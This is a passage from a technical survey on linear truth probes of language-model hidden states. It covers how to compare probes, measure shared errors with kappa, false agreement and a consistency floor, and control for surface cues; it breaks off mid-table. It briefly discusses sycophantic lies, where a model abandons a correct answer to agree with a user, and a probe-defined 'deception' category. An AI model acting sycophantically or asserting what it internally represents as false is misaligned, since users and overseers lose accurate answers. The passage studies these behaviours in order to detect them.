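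An unsupported claim can still be true. If the text mentions only Lyon and the description adds that the city is in France, a strict comparison with the text may count the addition as unsupported, even though this is the knowledge a fact probe is meant to detect. Researchers studying factual knowledge should therefore check added claims against the facts as well as the text. To credit the target with a correct addition, they also need a describer that couldn't have supplied the fact on its own.

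## Why different probes of one model disagree

A probe can pass every control described so far and still give only one of several possible readings of a model. A second Lyon probe, trained on different statements or at a different layer, may have the same AUROC as the first but reject some statements that the first accepts. Comparing several probes on the same model shows how much a result depends on the choice of probe.

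### Three ways to compare two probes

The quickest comparison is the cosine between the two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It needs no test items, but it treats every dimension of the hidden state equally, including those that barely vary. The cosine also depends on the layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth directions for the same statements with and without an accompanying text. In all four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in the middle ones.

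A second comparison is transfer, which means training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. A probe can do well on the second dataset because both share a cue other than truth, such as how likely the text is. It can also fail because the wording is new, even if the model represents truth the same way in both datasets.

The third comparison checks whether the two probes classify each statement the same way. Two probes that each classify 900 of 1,000 statements correctly have the same accuracy, but they could make the same 100 mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 200 statements. However, raw agreement depends heavily on the cutoffs. Two probes that each independently label a random 90% of statements as true would agree on about 82% of them.

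### Directions that point apart and classify alike

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, each with a variance of 1. The first tracks whether a statement is true, and the second tracks how likely its text is. Probe A uses only the first, with weights (1, 0), and probe B uses only the second, with weights (0, 1), so the cosine between their weight vectors is zero.

In Marks and Tegmark's plain city statements, the two properties had a correlation of 0.85, so the two probes' scores would too. If the scores are roughly normal and each cutoff is at the average, two probes whose scores have correlation $\rho$ give the same verdict with probability

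$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

which is 82% here. In negated statements the correlation was −0.63, and the same two probes would agree only 28% of the time. The weights and their cosine haven't changed, only the test statements.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data's hidden states, a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

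$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test items can be much lower than the cosine between their weight vectors. For example, if two probes read the same two activations with weights (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), the cosine between the weights is 0.83. But if the activations vary independently and the second has 100 times the variance of the first, the scores have a correlation of (1 − 9)/(1 + 9), or −0.8.

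In the study's hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

The 98% is less surprising given that each comparison involves a probe trained on the test domain. Those probes were nearly perfect there, so their scores nearly reproduce the labels, and any other probe whose scores correlate with theirs must also rank the statements well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled data from the new domain, so it can't replace testing the probe there, though it can explain the result.

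### One truth direction or many

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether a model has a general truth direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes for three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using seven question sets that covered general facts, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most probes did much worse on the other sets than on the one they were trained on, and most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

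Azizian and colleagues' best evidence comes from tests that gave the probes more help. Performance still dropped substantially when they trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh. They then fitted a weighted sum of the other six probes' directions to the seventh task, and this also did worse than a probe trained on that task without the constraint. A more flexible probe, which routed each input among 16 small neural networks, did no better on the unseen set than a linear one.

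"Orthogonal" overstates the geometry. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle, while unrelated directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. They also trained sparse probes, whose penalty sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different dimensions. Correlated features can also produce that result. In the two-number example, a sparse probe needs only one of the numbers, and small differences between datasets could determine which one gets a nonzero weight.

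*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which argues for both general and narrow truth directions, tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others. They did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on this role-play dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, which would be expected if it tracked obedience.

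Yet a single linear probe trained on all these domains together did well on each one. So a general direction may exist even when a probe transfers poorly, because training on one domain may fail to find it.

To separate general from narrow directions, the study repeatedly removed what it had found. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the step

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

deletes everything that a hidden state $h$ contains along $v$. The researchers trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction, trained another, and so on. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. After deleting several such directions, and others that only some domains shared, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these still did well on their own domain but were near chance elsewhere.

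This is good evidence that a probe can find both kinds of direction, but weaker evidence that the narrow ones encode truth, because a surface cue in one dataset would also produce a direction that works only on that dataset. A language model wrote most of the statements, and the study acknowledges that this may have introduced such cues.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven sets, and it did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. Their explanation is that directions at right angles can be added without interfering with each other, but a general direction would also produce this result. In both studies, probes transferred well between datasets of factual statements or questions, which is the case that matters most for the Lyon probe.

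They also used different labels. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether the model's own answer was right, so their probes could rely on signs of difficulty, which may differ between biology and arithmetic. The other study mostly used statements that the researchers supplied. To decide between the two accounts, a researcher could:

1. Train truth and correctness probes on the same topics, model, layer and token position.
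2. Hold out one whole domain and add training domains one at a time. If a general direction exists, the score on the held-out domain should approach that of a probe trained there.
3. Run a text-only baseline on each domain, to check whether wording explains the narrow directions.

The answer may not hold for every version of a model, because training a model to be a chat assistant can change how probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Two Qwen models showed a similar change only when the researchers used a stronger weight penalty, so this comparison also depended on how they fitted the probe.

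### Contradictory verdicts on the same questions

Transfer scores don't show whether two methods agree about a particular question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal et al., 2025) compares the verdicts of six methods for deciding whether a model knows an answer. Only one, a trained classifier, reads hidden states. The others use the answer's probability, the model's stated confidence score, the model's judgement of its own answer, whether it asks for more information, or whether it chooses an added "none of the above" option.

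One study tested six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue). It then added spaces or typos, shuffled the answer options, or put a worked example in the prompt. None of these changes should affect what a model knows.

Their main measure looks at accepted and rejected questions separately. If a method accepts the set $A_1$ with the original prompt and $A_2$ with the changed one, and rejects $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

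$$J_A=\frac{|A_1\cap A_2|}{|A_1\cup A_2|},\qquad J_R=\frac{|R_1\cap R_2|}{|R_1\cup R_2|},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{2J_AJ_R}{J_A+J_R}$$

The table shows Mistral-7B on MMLU after shuffling the options.

| Method | Overlap | Questions with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 40% | 75% |
| Stated confidence | 61% | 76% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 60% | 81% |
| "None of the above" | 39% | 93% |
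| Request for more information | 62% | 89% |
| Judging its own answer | 46% | 63% |

The study's headline figure of about 40% agreement is an overlap, so it does not mean that 60% of the verdicts changed. For example, the "none of the above" method rarely rejects anything, so it gave the same verdict on 93% of questions. But of the questions it rejected in either version, it rejected only 25% in both.

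Some of the changes after shuffling are legitimate, because Mistral often chose a different answer, and a correctness probe should change its verdict if a right answer becomes a wrong one. Adding spaces is a cleaner test. Mistral gave the same answer to 95% of the questions that the hidden-state classifier accepted both with and without the added spaces, but the two sets of accepted questions still overlapped by only 58%.

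The usual summary scores do not show this instability. For Mistral's judgements of its own answers, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for rejected questions, was 0.50 both on the original prompts and on the versions with spaces, typos and shuffled options, even though the method rejected different questions each time.

Agreement between methods was lower still. On HellaSwag, two pairs of methods, including the hidden-state classifier and the request for more information, gave the same verdict about Mistral on only 7% of questions. This low agreement probably reflects the methods' cutoffs more than the model's knowledge. If one method rejects 95% of questions and another accepts 98%, they agree about 7% of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues found that rejection rates differed widely, and that automatic tuning sometimes chose a cutoff that rejected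 or accepted nearly everything. Replacing extreme cutoffs with 0.5 raised one method's overlap after shuffling from 5% to 48%.

To keep cutoffs from distorting the comparison, a researcher can set each method to accept the same share of questions, or compare the rankings before applying any cutoff.

### When the probe contradicts the model's answer

A probe may also classify a statement as false when the model's output treats it as true. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted such cases by how confident the probe and the output were. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021, and defined three kinds of disagreement:

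- In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this word from earlier work without claiming that the model intends anything.
- In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

"Deception" was common on only one of three datasets, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe was right 88.6% of the time. A weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

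The probes had an advantage because they were trained on each dataset, while the models answered without any examples. When Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the questions, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on the third dataset.

More recent work shows that a badly placed cutoff can make a model look ignorant. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* returned to the model that answered yes to all 1,200 logic questions and measured how strongly it preferred "yes" each time, using the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities:

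$$m=\text{logit}(\text{yes})-\text{logit}(\text{no})$$

The model's margin for "yes" over "no" was always positive, but it was usually larger when "yes" was correct. The margin's AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the cutoff to a value fitted on other logical structures raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin's AUROC was 0.980 and the probe's was 0.989. So most of the probe's signal was already in the smaller model's output, and nearly all of it was in the larger model's output.

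Comparing the margin with the probe helps locate the problem. If both score well but the answers are poor, the cutoff is wrong. If only the probe scores well, the output isn't using information the probe can extract. If both are near 0.5, there may be nothing to extract. In a maze task with long paths, for example, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

These tests covered logic and spatial reasoning, and hidden states do sometimes add information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding them to output-based signals raised the AUROC for detecting wrong multiple-choice answers by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were at most 0.004 on a task of recognising invented identifiers, because the output-based signals were already nearly perfect.

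Probes can decode both the correct answer and the model's own choice from the same hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. A "truth" probe that disagrees with the model's output may therefore be using different information from those hidden states.

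### Hidden factual knowledge in *Inside-Out*

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) makes a careful case that models know facts they don't express. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. It calls this knowledge hidden if a score based on hidden states ranks answers better than any score based on the output.

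The study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one from a database if it hadn't appeared. One output score was the model's probability of generating the answer, and another was the probability that the model would call it true. The internal score came from a linear probe. The table shows the study's example, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", for Gemma-2-9B. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

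| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

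The probe ranks every pair correctly, although with a cutoff of 0.5 it would reject all six answers.

Across all models and relations, the probe beat the best output score, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A badly placed cutoff can't explain these results, because they depend only on how the answers to each question rank.

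The probe may still have supplied part of the answer, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores used none. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data. For marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question. Halving the training set hardly changed the probe's performance. These checks make it unlikely that the probe memorised the facts themselves.

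The probe could have learned what a correct answer usually looks like. The correct answers in its training data were the model's top choices, kept only if they exactly matched the database. The wrong ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely words much more common. In testing, 64% of the questions needed the database's answer added. A probe that prefers names written in the database's style would rank many of these additions highly without using any knowledge of the fact. In the Volvo example, the database's wording, "Volvo Buses", scores 0.465, while "Volvo", which is also correct, scores 0.080, barely above "BMW Group". This is what the explanation predicts, though one example is weak evidence.

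To test it, a researcher could add wrong candidates taken from the database's answers to other questions, such as the manufacturers of other vehicles. These have the same style as the right answer, so only knowledge of the fact would distinguish it. The researcher should also train a classifier on the same 2,000 pairs, giving it only the text of each question and answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that, for answers the model generates freely, ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data.

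A fair comparison would also use labels to tune the output-based method, for example by fitting the best combination of output scores on the same labelled questions. Without that step, the 40% gap includes both knowledge that doesn't show up in the model's output and the probe's gain from training on labels.

### Choosing a set of probes and reporting all of it

Refitting one probe with five random seeds tests little, because all five may learn the same surface cue. A useful set contains probes that are likely to fail for different reasons. For the Lyon example, it might look like this:

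| Method | Training data | What it helps to detect if it disagrees with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Plain and negated city statements | Weights that depend on correlated features, such as a city's fame |
| Logistic regression | The same statements | The same, from the other side |
| Logistic regression | Other relations, such as companies and their founders | Features specific to cities |
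| Logistic regression | Statements under instructions to answer truthfully or falsely | Obedience in place of truth |
| Four-class correctness probe | The model's own answers | A difference between supplied statements and generated ones |
| Yes–no margin with a fitted cutoff | A few labelled statements, no hidden states | Information missing from the output |

The researcher should decide on this list, along with each probe's layer and cutoff, before looking at the test scores. Choosing the best of six probes after seeing the scores inflates the result in the same way as choosing the best of many layers.

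All six methods then score the same test statements. The report should give each method's AUROC on every dataset, the correlation between each pair's scores, and the share of statements each pair classifies differently when both methods label the same number true. Training each probe twice, on separate halves of its data, shows how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone. If two versions of the same probe differ on 8% of statements, a 10% difference between two methods is weak evidence that the methods themselves differ.

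Averaging scores across probes can hide the most informative result. If five probes score 0.95 and one scores 0.60, the average is 0.89. If the low-scoring probe is the one trained under conflicting instructions, the other five may be tracking the expected answer. Publishing each probe's classification of every statement lets readers check whether the probes make the same mistakes, which affects how much evidence their agreement provides.

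## When agreement between probes shows shared factual content

Suppose two Lyon probes, trained on different statements, both accept "Cusco is in Peru". Their agreement could have any of four causes, so it does not by itself confirm that the model knows where Cusco is.

| Source of agreement | How it arises | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Each probe accepts about half of all statements, so their verdicts often match by luck | Kappa |
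| Shared surface cues | Both probes respond to the wording, such as the absence of "not" | Text-only classifiers; inputs with no relevant fact |
| Shared error | Both probes accept the same false statement | Labels or, in part, pairs of contradictory statements |
| Shared knowledge | Both probes respond to what the model learned about Cusco | Agreement that remains after the other checks |

These sources can overlap, since a surface cue can also cause a shared error. Shared errors make agreement between probes less informative about whether Cusco is in Peru, but they can be useful evidence that two probes read the same content from a model. If the model has wrongly learned that Cusco is in Chile, two probes that read this content should both label "Cusco is in Chile" as true.

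### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares how often two probes agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of statements on which the verdicts match, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Kappa depends on how chance agreement, $p_e$, is defined. Suppose half the statements are true and two probes, each 90% accurate on both true and false statements, make unrelated errors. They agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of statements. If chance means that each probe accepts a random half, $p_e$ is 50% and kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" on a common scale even though the probes have nothing in common except being mostly right.

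*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people, avoids this by applying kappa to whether each answer is correct. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expected agreement becomes

$$p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

This gives an expected agreement of 82% for the two probes, so kappa is zero. Expected agreement rises quickly with accuracy. At 95% accuracy it is already 90.5%, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out.

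*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets this version of kappa in terms of copying. For two equally accurate classifiers, a kappa of 0.3 would be expected if one copied the other on 30% of items and responded independently on the rest. This interpretation doesn't hold when accuracies differ. A 95%-accurate probe and an 80%-accurate one can't have a kappa above 0.35, even if the weaker probe makes every mistake that the stronger one makes. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In the paper's simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

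Fact probes need a further change because they have more than two possible answers. If one probe places Lyon in Peru and another places it in Chile, both are wrong, and kappa on correctness counts this as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that counts only matching answers. It can also use the probabilities that each classifier gives to the options. With $m$ options and one answer from each classifier, the expected agreement is

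$$p_e=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

because two wrong answers coincide by luck only once in $m-1$ times.

### How often two probes accept the same false statement

Kappa treats all errors alike, but someone relying on two probes mostly needs to know how often both accept a false statement. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement and measure it as a share of all false statements.

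For a false statement, let $E_1$ be 1 if probe 1 accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define $E_2$ in the same way for probe 2. Their averages are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both probes are wrong, so false agreement is the average of that product. By the definition of covariance,

$$\text{FA}=\mathbb E[E_1E_2]=p_1p_2+\operatorname{Cov}(E_1,E_2)$$

A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has variance $p(1-p)$. Writing the covariance as the error correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations gives

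$$\text{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The $p_1p_2$ term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the other term is the overlap due to correlation.

If two probes are each 90% accurate on both true and false statements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each class, then both probes accept $0.01+0.3\times0.09=3.7\%$ of the false statements and $0.81+0.3\times0.09=83.7\%$ of the true ones.

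| Error correlation | True statements both accept | False statements both accept | Probability that a jointly accepted statement is true | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 810 | 10 | 98.8% | 82.0% |
| 0.3 | 837 | 37 | 95.8% | 87.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 900 | 100 | 90.0% | 100% |

A statement that one probe accepts is already 90% likely to be true, so a second probe with identical errors adds no evidence. As the probes' errors become more correlated, the probes agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. If only one statement in ten is true, the three probabilities fall to 90%, 72% and 50%.

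When two probes have different error rates, their errors can be only moderately correlated even if the less accurate probe makes every error the more accurate one makes. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. False agreement, where both probes give the same wrong answer, would be 0.5% if the errors were independent and can be at most 5%, the lower of the two rates. At that maximum, the correlation is only 0.69. Researchers should therefore report false agreement and both error rates as well as the correlation.

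### Shared errors in 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for pairs of models, using 15 open models from five families (1.7 to 405 billion parameters) and five datasets of true and false claims. For each model, they compared a probe on the final layer with the model's output, the probability of "Yes" after "Is this claim true?". The outputs accepted far more claims than the probes did, and this alone raised the outputs' false agreement to 30.2%. The table shows the results after setting each output's cutoff so that it accepted as many claims as the matching difference-of-means probe.

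| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were no more independent than errors in the models' outputs. The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without examples. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but hardly changed on simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

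Both probes in a pair were trained on the same claims, which could itself produce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by refitting the two probes on separate halves of the training data. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for difference-of-means probes, and false agreement stayed about the same. Shared training items therefore explain little of the overlap in errors in this study.

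A common precaution is to pair models from different families, but this helped very little.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell for both kinds of probe, but correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so researchers should measure the pair they choose rather than rely on the models having different developers.

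A researcher looking for false claims among those that both probes accept can start with the ones that at least one probe scored close to its cutoff. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked the accepted claims this way, 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% overall.

### The consistency floor

Computing false agreement requires knowing which statements are false. Gorbett and colleagues also give a lower bound that needs no labels, beyond those used to train the probes. They call it the consistency floor, and it uses pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "Lyon is in Peru" and "Lyon is not in Peru". These are the possible outcomes when two probes give the same verdicts and accept at least one statement:

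| "Lyon is in Peru" | "Lyon is not in Peru" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | Both accept | Both probes are wrong about one statement |
| Both accept | Both reject | Both probes are wrong about both statements (a shared flip) |
| Both reject | Both accept | Both probes are right |

A probe that accepts both statements has contradicted itself, so it must have accepted a false one. If both probes do this on the same pair, they have accepted the same false statement, whichever one that is. For $N$ pairs,

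$$\text{CF}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which both probes accept both statements}}{N}\le\text{FA}$$

Suppose we test two probes on 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Both probes classify the false statement as true in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they also both classify the true statement as true. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%.

The floor does not count shared flips because they produce the same pattern of verdicts as correct answers. If Lyon were in Peru, accepting "Lyon is in Peru" and rejecting its negation would be correct. Swapping the truth values of each statement and its negation turns every shared flip into a shared success without changing any verdict, so no statistic computed from the verdicts alone can distinguish the two.

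The floor also depends on how researchers built the classifiers. Across four datasets, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the outputs' false agreement at their usual cutoffs, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. With cutoffs matched to the probes, the range was 30% to 78%, compared with 5% to 77% for the probes. Probes trained on negated statements produce fewer contradictions, so flips make up more of their remaining errors. On one reading-comprehension dataset, adding the contradictory statements to the training data cut the floor's share of false agreement from 20% to 5% for difference-of-means probes. A floor near zero is therefore weak evidence that two probes share few errors.

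The guarantee fails if both statements in a pair are true or both are false. Statements about invented cities are therefore unsuitable, because their truth is debatable.

### Agreement between different models

When several models give the same answer, they may have learned the same mistake. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring conversations. Their kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 with one another, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with a human reference. A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed 50 sampled answers per question on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, were the same, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more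 alike as the models become more capable, so better models don't necessarily provide more independent checks.

Other studies compare hidden states directly, without fitting truth probes. They run two models on the same texts and measure, for example, whether texts with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in the other. Even unrelated hidden states can produce a positive score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for some common measures this chance score grows with the ratio $d/n$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden states and $n$ is the number of texts. Larger models can therefore get higher similarity scores even when they don't have more in common.

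A permutation null measures the similarity score expected by chance. The researcher keeps one model's hidden states in order, shuffles the other model's hidden states across texts, and recomputes the similarity, repeating this many times. If the real score is the highest from many pairs of layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest from those pairs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, so that its layers still correspond to one another. Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent convergence between models disappeared after such a correction, although the same items still tended to be nearest neighbours in different models.

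Agreement above this null shows only that the two models respond to the same texts in related ways. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five models agreed on the distances between 160 short texts, and repeated the test with a second set.

| Depth in the network | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.90 and 0.93 |
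| Middle of the network | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Final layer | 0.64 and 0.65 |

The null distribution was centred on zero, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04, so every figure is far above chance. But at the embedding layer the models have only looked up a vector for each token. The very high agreement there comes from words the texts share, and it would easily pass a permutation test.

In the study by Gabriel and colleagues, a question's position in a space shared by the five models also mainly showed whether the question was arithmetic or factual. The researchers first thought it predicted whether Pythia, one of the models, would answer correctly. Neighbouring questions had the same outcome 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but Pythia had answered 21 of the 24 factual questions correctly and none of the 24 arithmetic ones, so questions of the same kind usually had the same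 outcome. Among factual questions alone, neighbours matched 83.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% by chance, and 24 questions are too few to establish a difference that small.

Untrained networks provide a stricter baseline because they receive the same words but have learned nothing. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much language models with random weights agree on each text's nearest neighbours. The overlap was 0.4 to 0.8 within a model family and about 0.35 between families. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks also share structure well above chance, although this structure differs strongly from that of trained networks. Similarity between two trained models is therefore evidence of shared learning only to the extent that it exceeds the similarity between untrained versions of them.

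Agreement between probes need not reflect shared factual content. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru" may have similar representations within each of two models because the sentences share most of their words, whether or not either model knows where Lyon is.

### Shared ignorance and shared knowledge

Models may also agree because they lack the same facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, in Arabic and English, about 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They sampled eight answers to each question and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right and unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts counted as unknown.

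One study compared two models' sets of facts using Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. For models from different families, the sets of unknown facts overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91 and the sets of known facts by 0.16 to 0.61.

Much of this difference follows from the sizes of the sets. If two models each lack a random 90% of the facts, the expected overlaps are

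$$\frac{0.81}{0.99}=0.82\ \text{(unknown)},\qquad\frac{0.01}{0.19}=0.05\ \text{(known)}$$

The models' unknown sets overlapped more than their known sets in absolute terms, but the overlap between known sets is much harder to explain by chance. The known sets overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for the unknown sets.

Two correctness probes tested on obscure facts could agree on most questions just by predicting "wrong" each time. The researcher should report the probes' agreement separately for questions that the models answer correctly.

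### Agreement between languages

If a model accepts the same fact in English and Persian, it may have one representation of the fact that serves both languages. It may instead have learned the fact separately in each language, or guessed from shallow associations. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using a small model trained on English. They continued its training on Persian text after removing every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. Most facts that the model knew in English didn't carry over into Persian.

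More knowledge also seemed to transfer when the wrong answers were random than when they were all plausible, because with random ones the model could often do well by linking a Persian name to an Iranian city. Two Lyon probes may likewise agree in rejecting "Lyon is in Peru" because the name sounds French. "Lyon is in Belgium" would be a harder test, since Belgium also has French place names.

Another weakness of consistency between languages as a measure is that a model counts as consistent when it gets a claim wrong in both. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports how many claims a model judges correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The figure was 15.7% across eight models and 1,500 claims in eight languages.

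### A test for shared factual content

A researcher can combine these checks into one test of whether two probes share factual content:

1. Fit the probes on different cities and different wordings. For example, train probe A on statements like "Lyon is in France" and probe B on statements like "Peru is the country where Cusco is located". Choose their layers and cutoffs on separate data.
2. Score both probes on new cities, in a wording that neither has been trained on. Include neighbouring countries among the false answers.
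3. Measure whether the probes agree about particular statements beyond what the true labels and surface cues explain.
4. Repeat the measurement on content-free inputs, such as statements about invented cities.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, including training the probes, on the same network with random weights.

If the probes share factual content, their agreement should be clearly lower on content-free inputs and in the untrained network.

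For step 3, the researcher can predict each probe's score from the true label and from surface cues such as length, negation and the country named, then correlate what remains:

$$r=\operatorname{corr}\big(s_A-\hat s_A,\;s_B-\hat s_B\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the probes' scores, and $\hat s_A$ and $\hat s_B$ are the predictions, fitted on other cities. Without this adjustment, two classifiers can agree almost perfectly because they share a cue. When Garg trained classifiers on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, the text classifier was always wrong and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe was wrong about 93% of the time, so their verdicts must have matched on about 93% of statements.

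Adding the statement's log-probability to the surface cues being controlled for removes agreement due to likely wording, but it may also remove agreement due to knowledge, since a model that has learned where Lyon is assigns a higher probability to the true statement. The researcher should report $r$ with and without this control.

Step 4 matters because raw agreement alone can be misleading. Suppose two probes agree on 90% of real statements and 85% of statements about invented cities. Going by these figures alone, only five percentage points of their agreement depend on a real fact being present. With 400 statements in each set, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 0.4 to 9.6 points.

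Even so, the 85% can mean different things depending on how many invented statements each probe accepts. The table is for two probes that are each 85% accurate on real statements, and its kappa values exclude the agreement expected from their accuracy or acceptance rates.

| Test statements | Each probe accepts | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 50% | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
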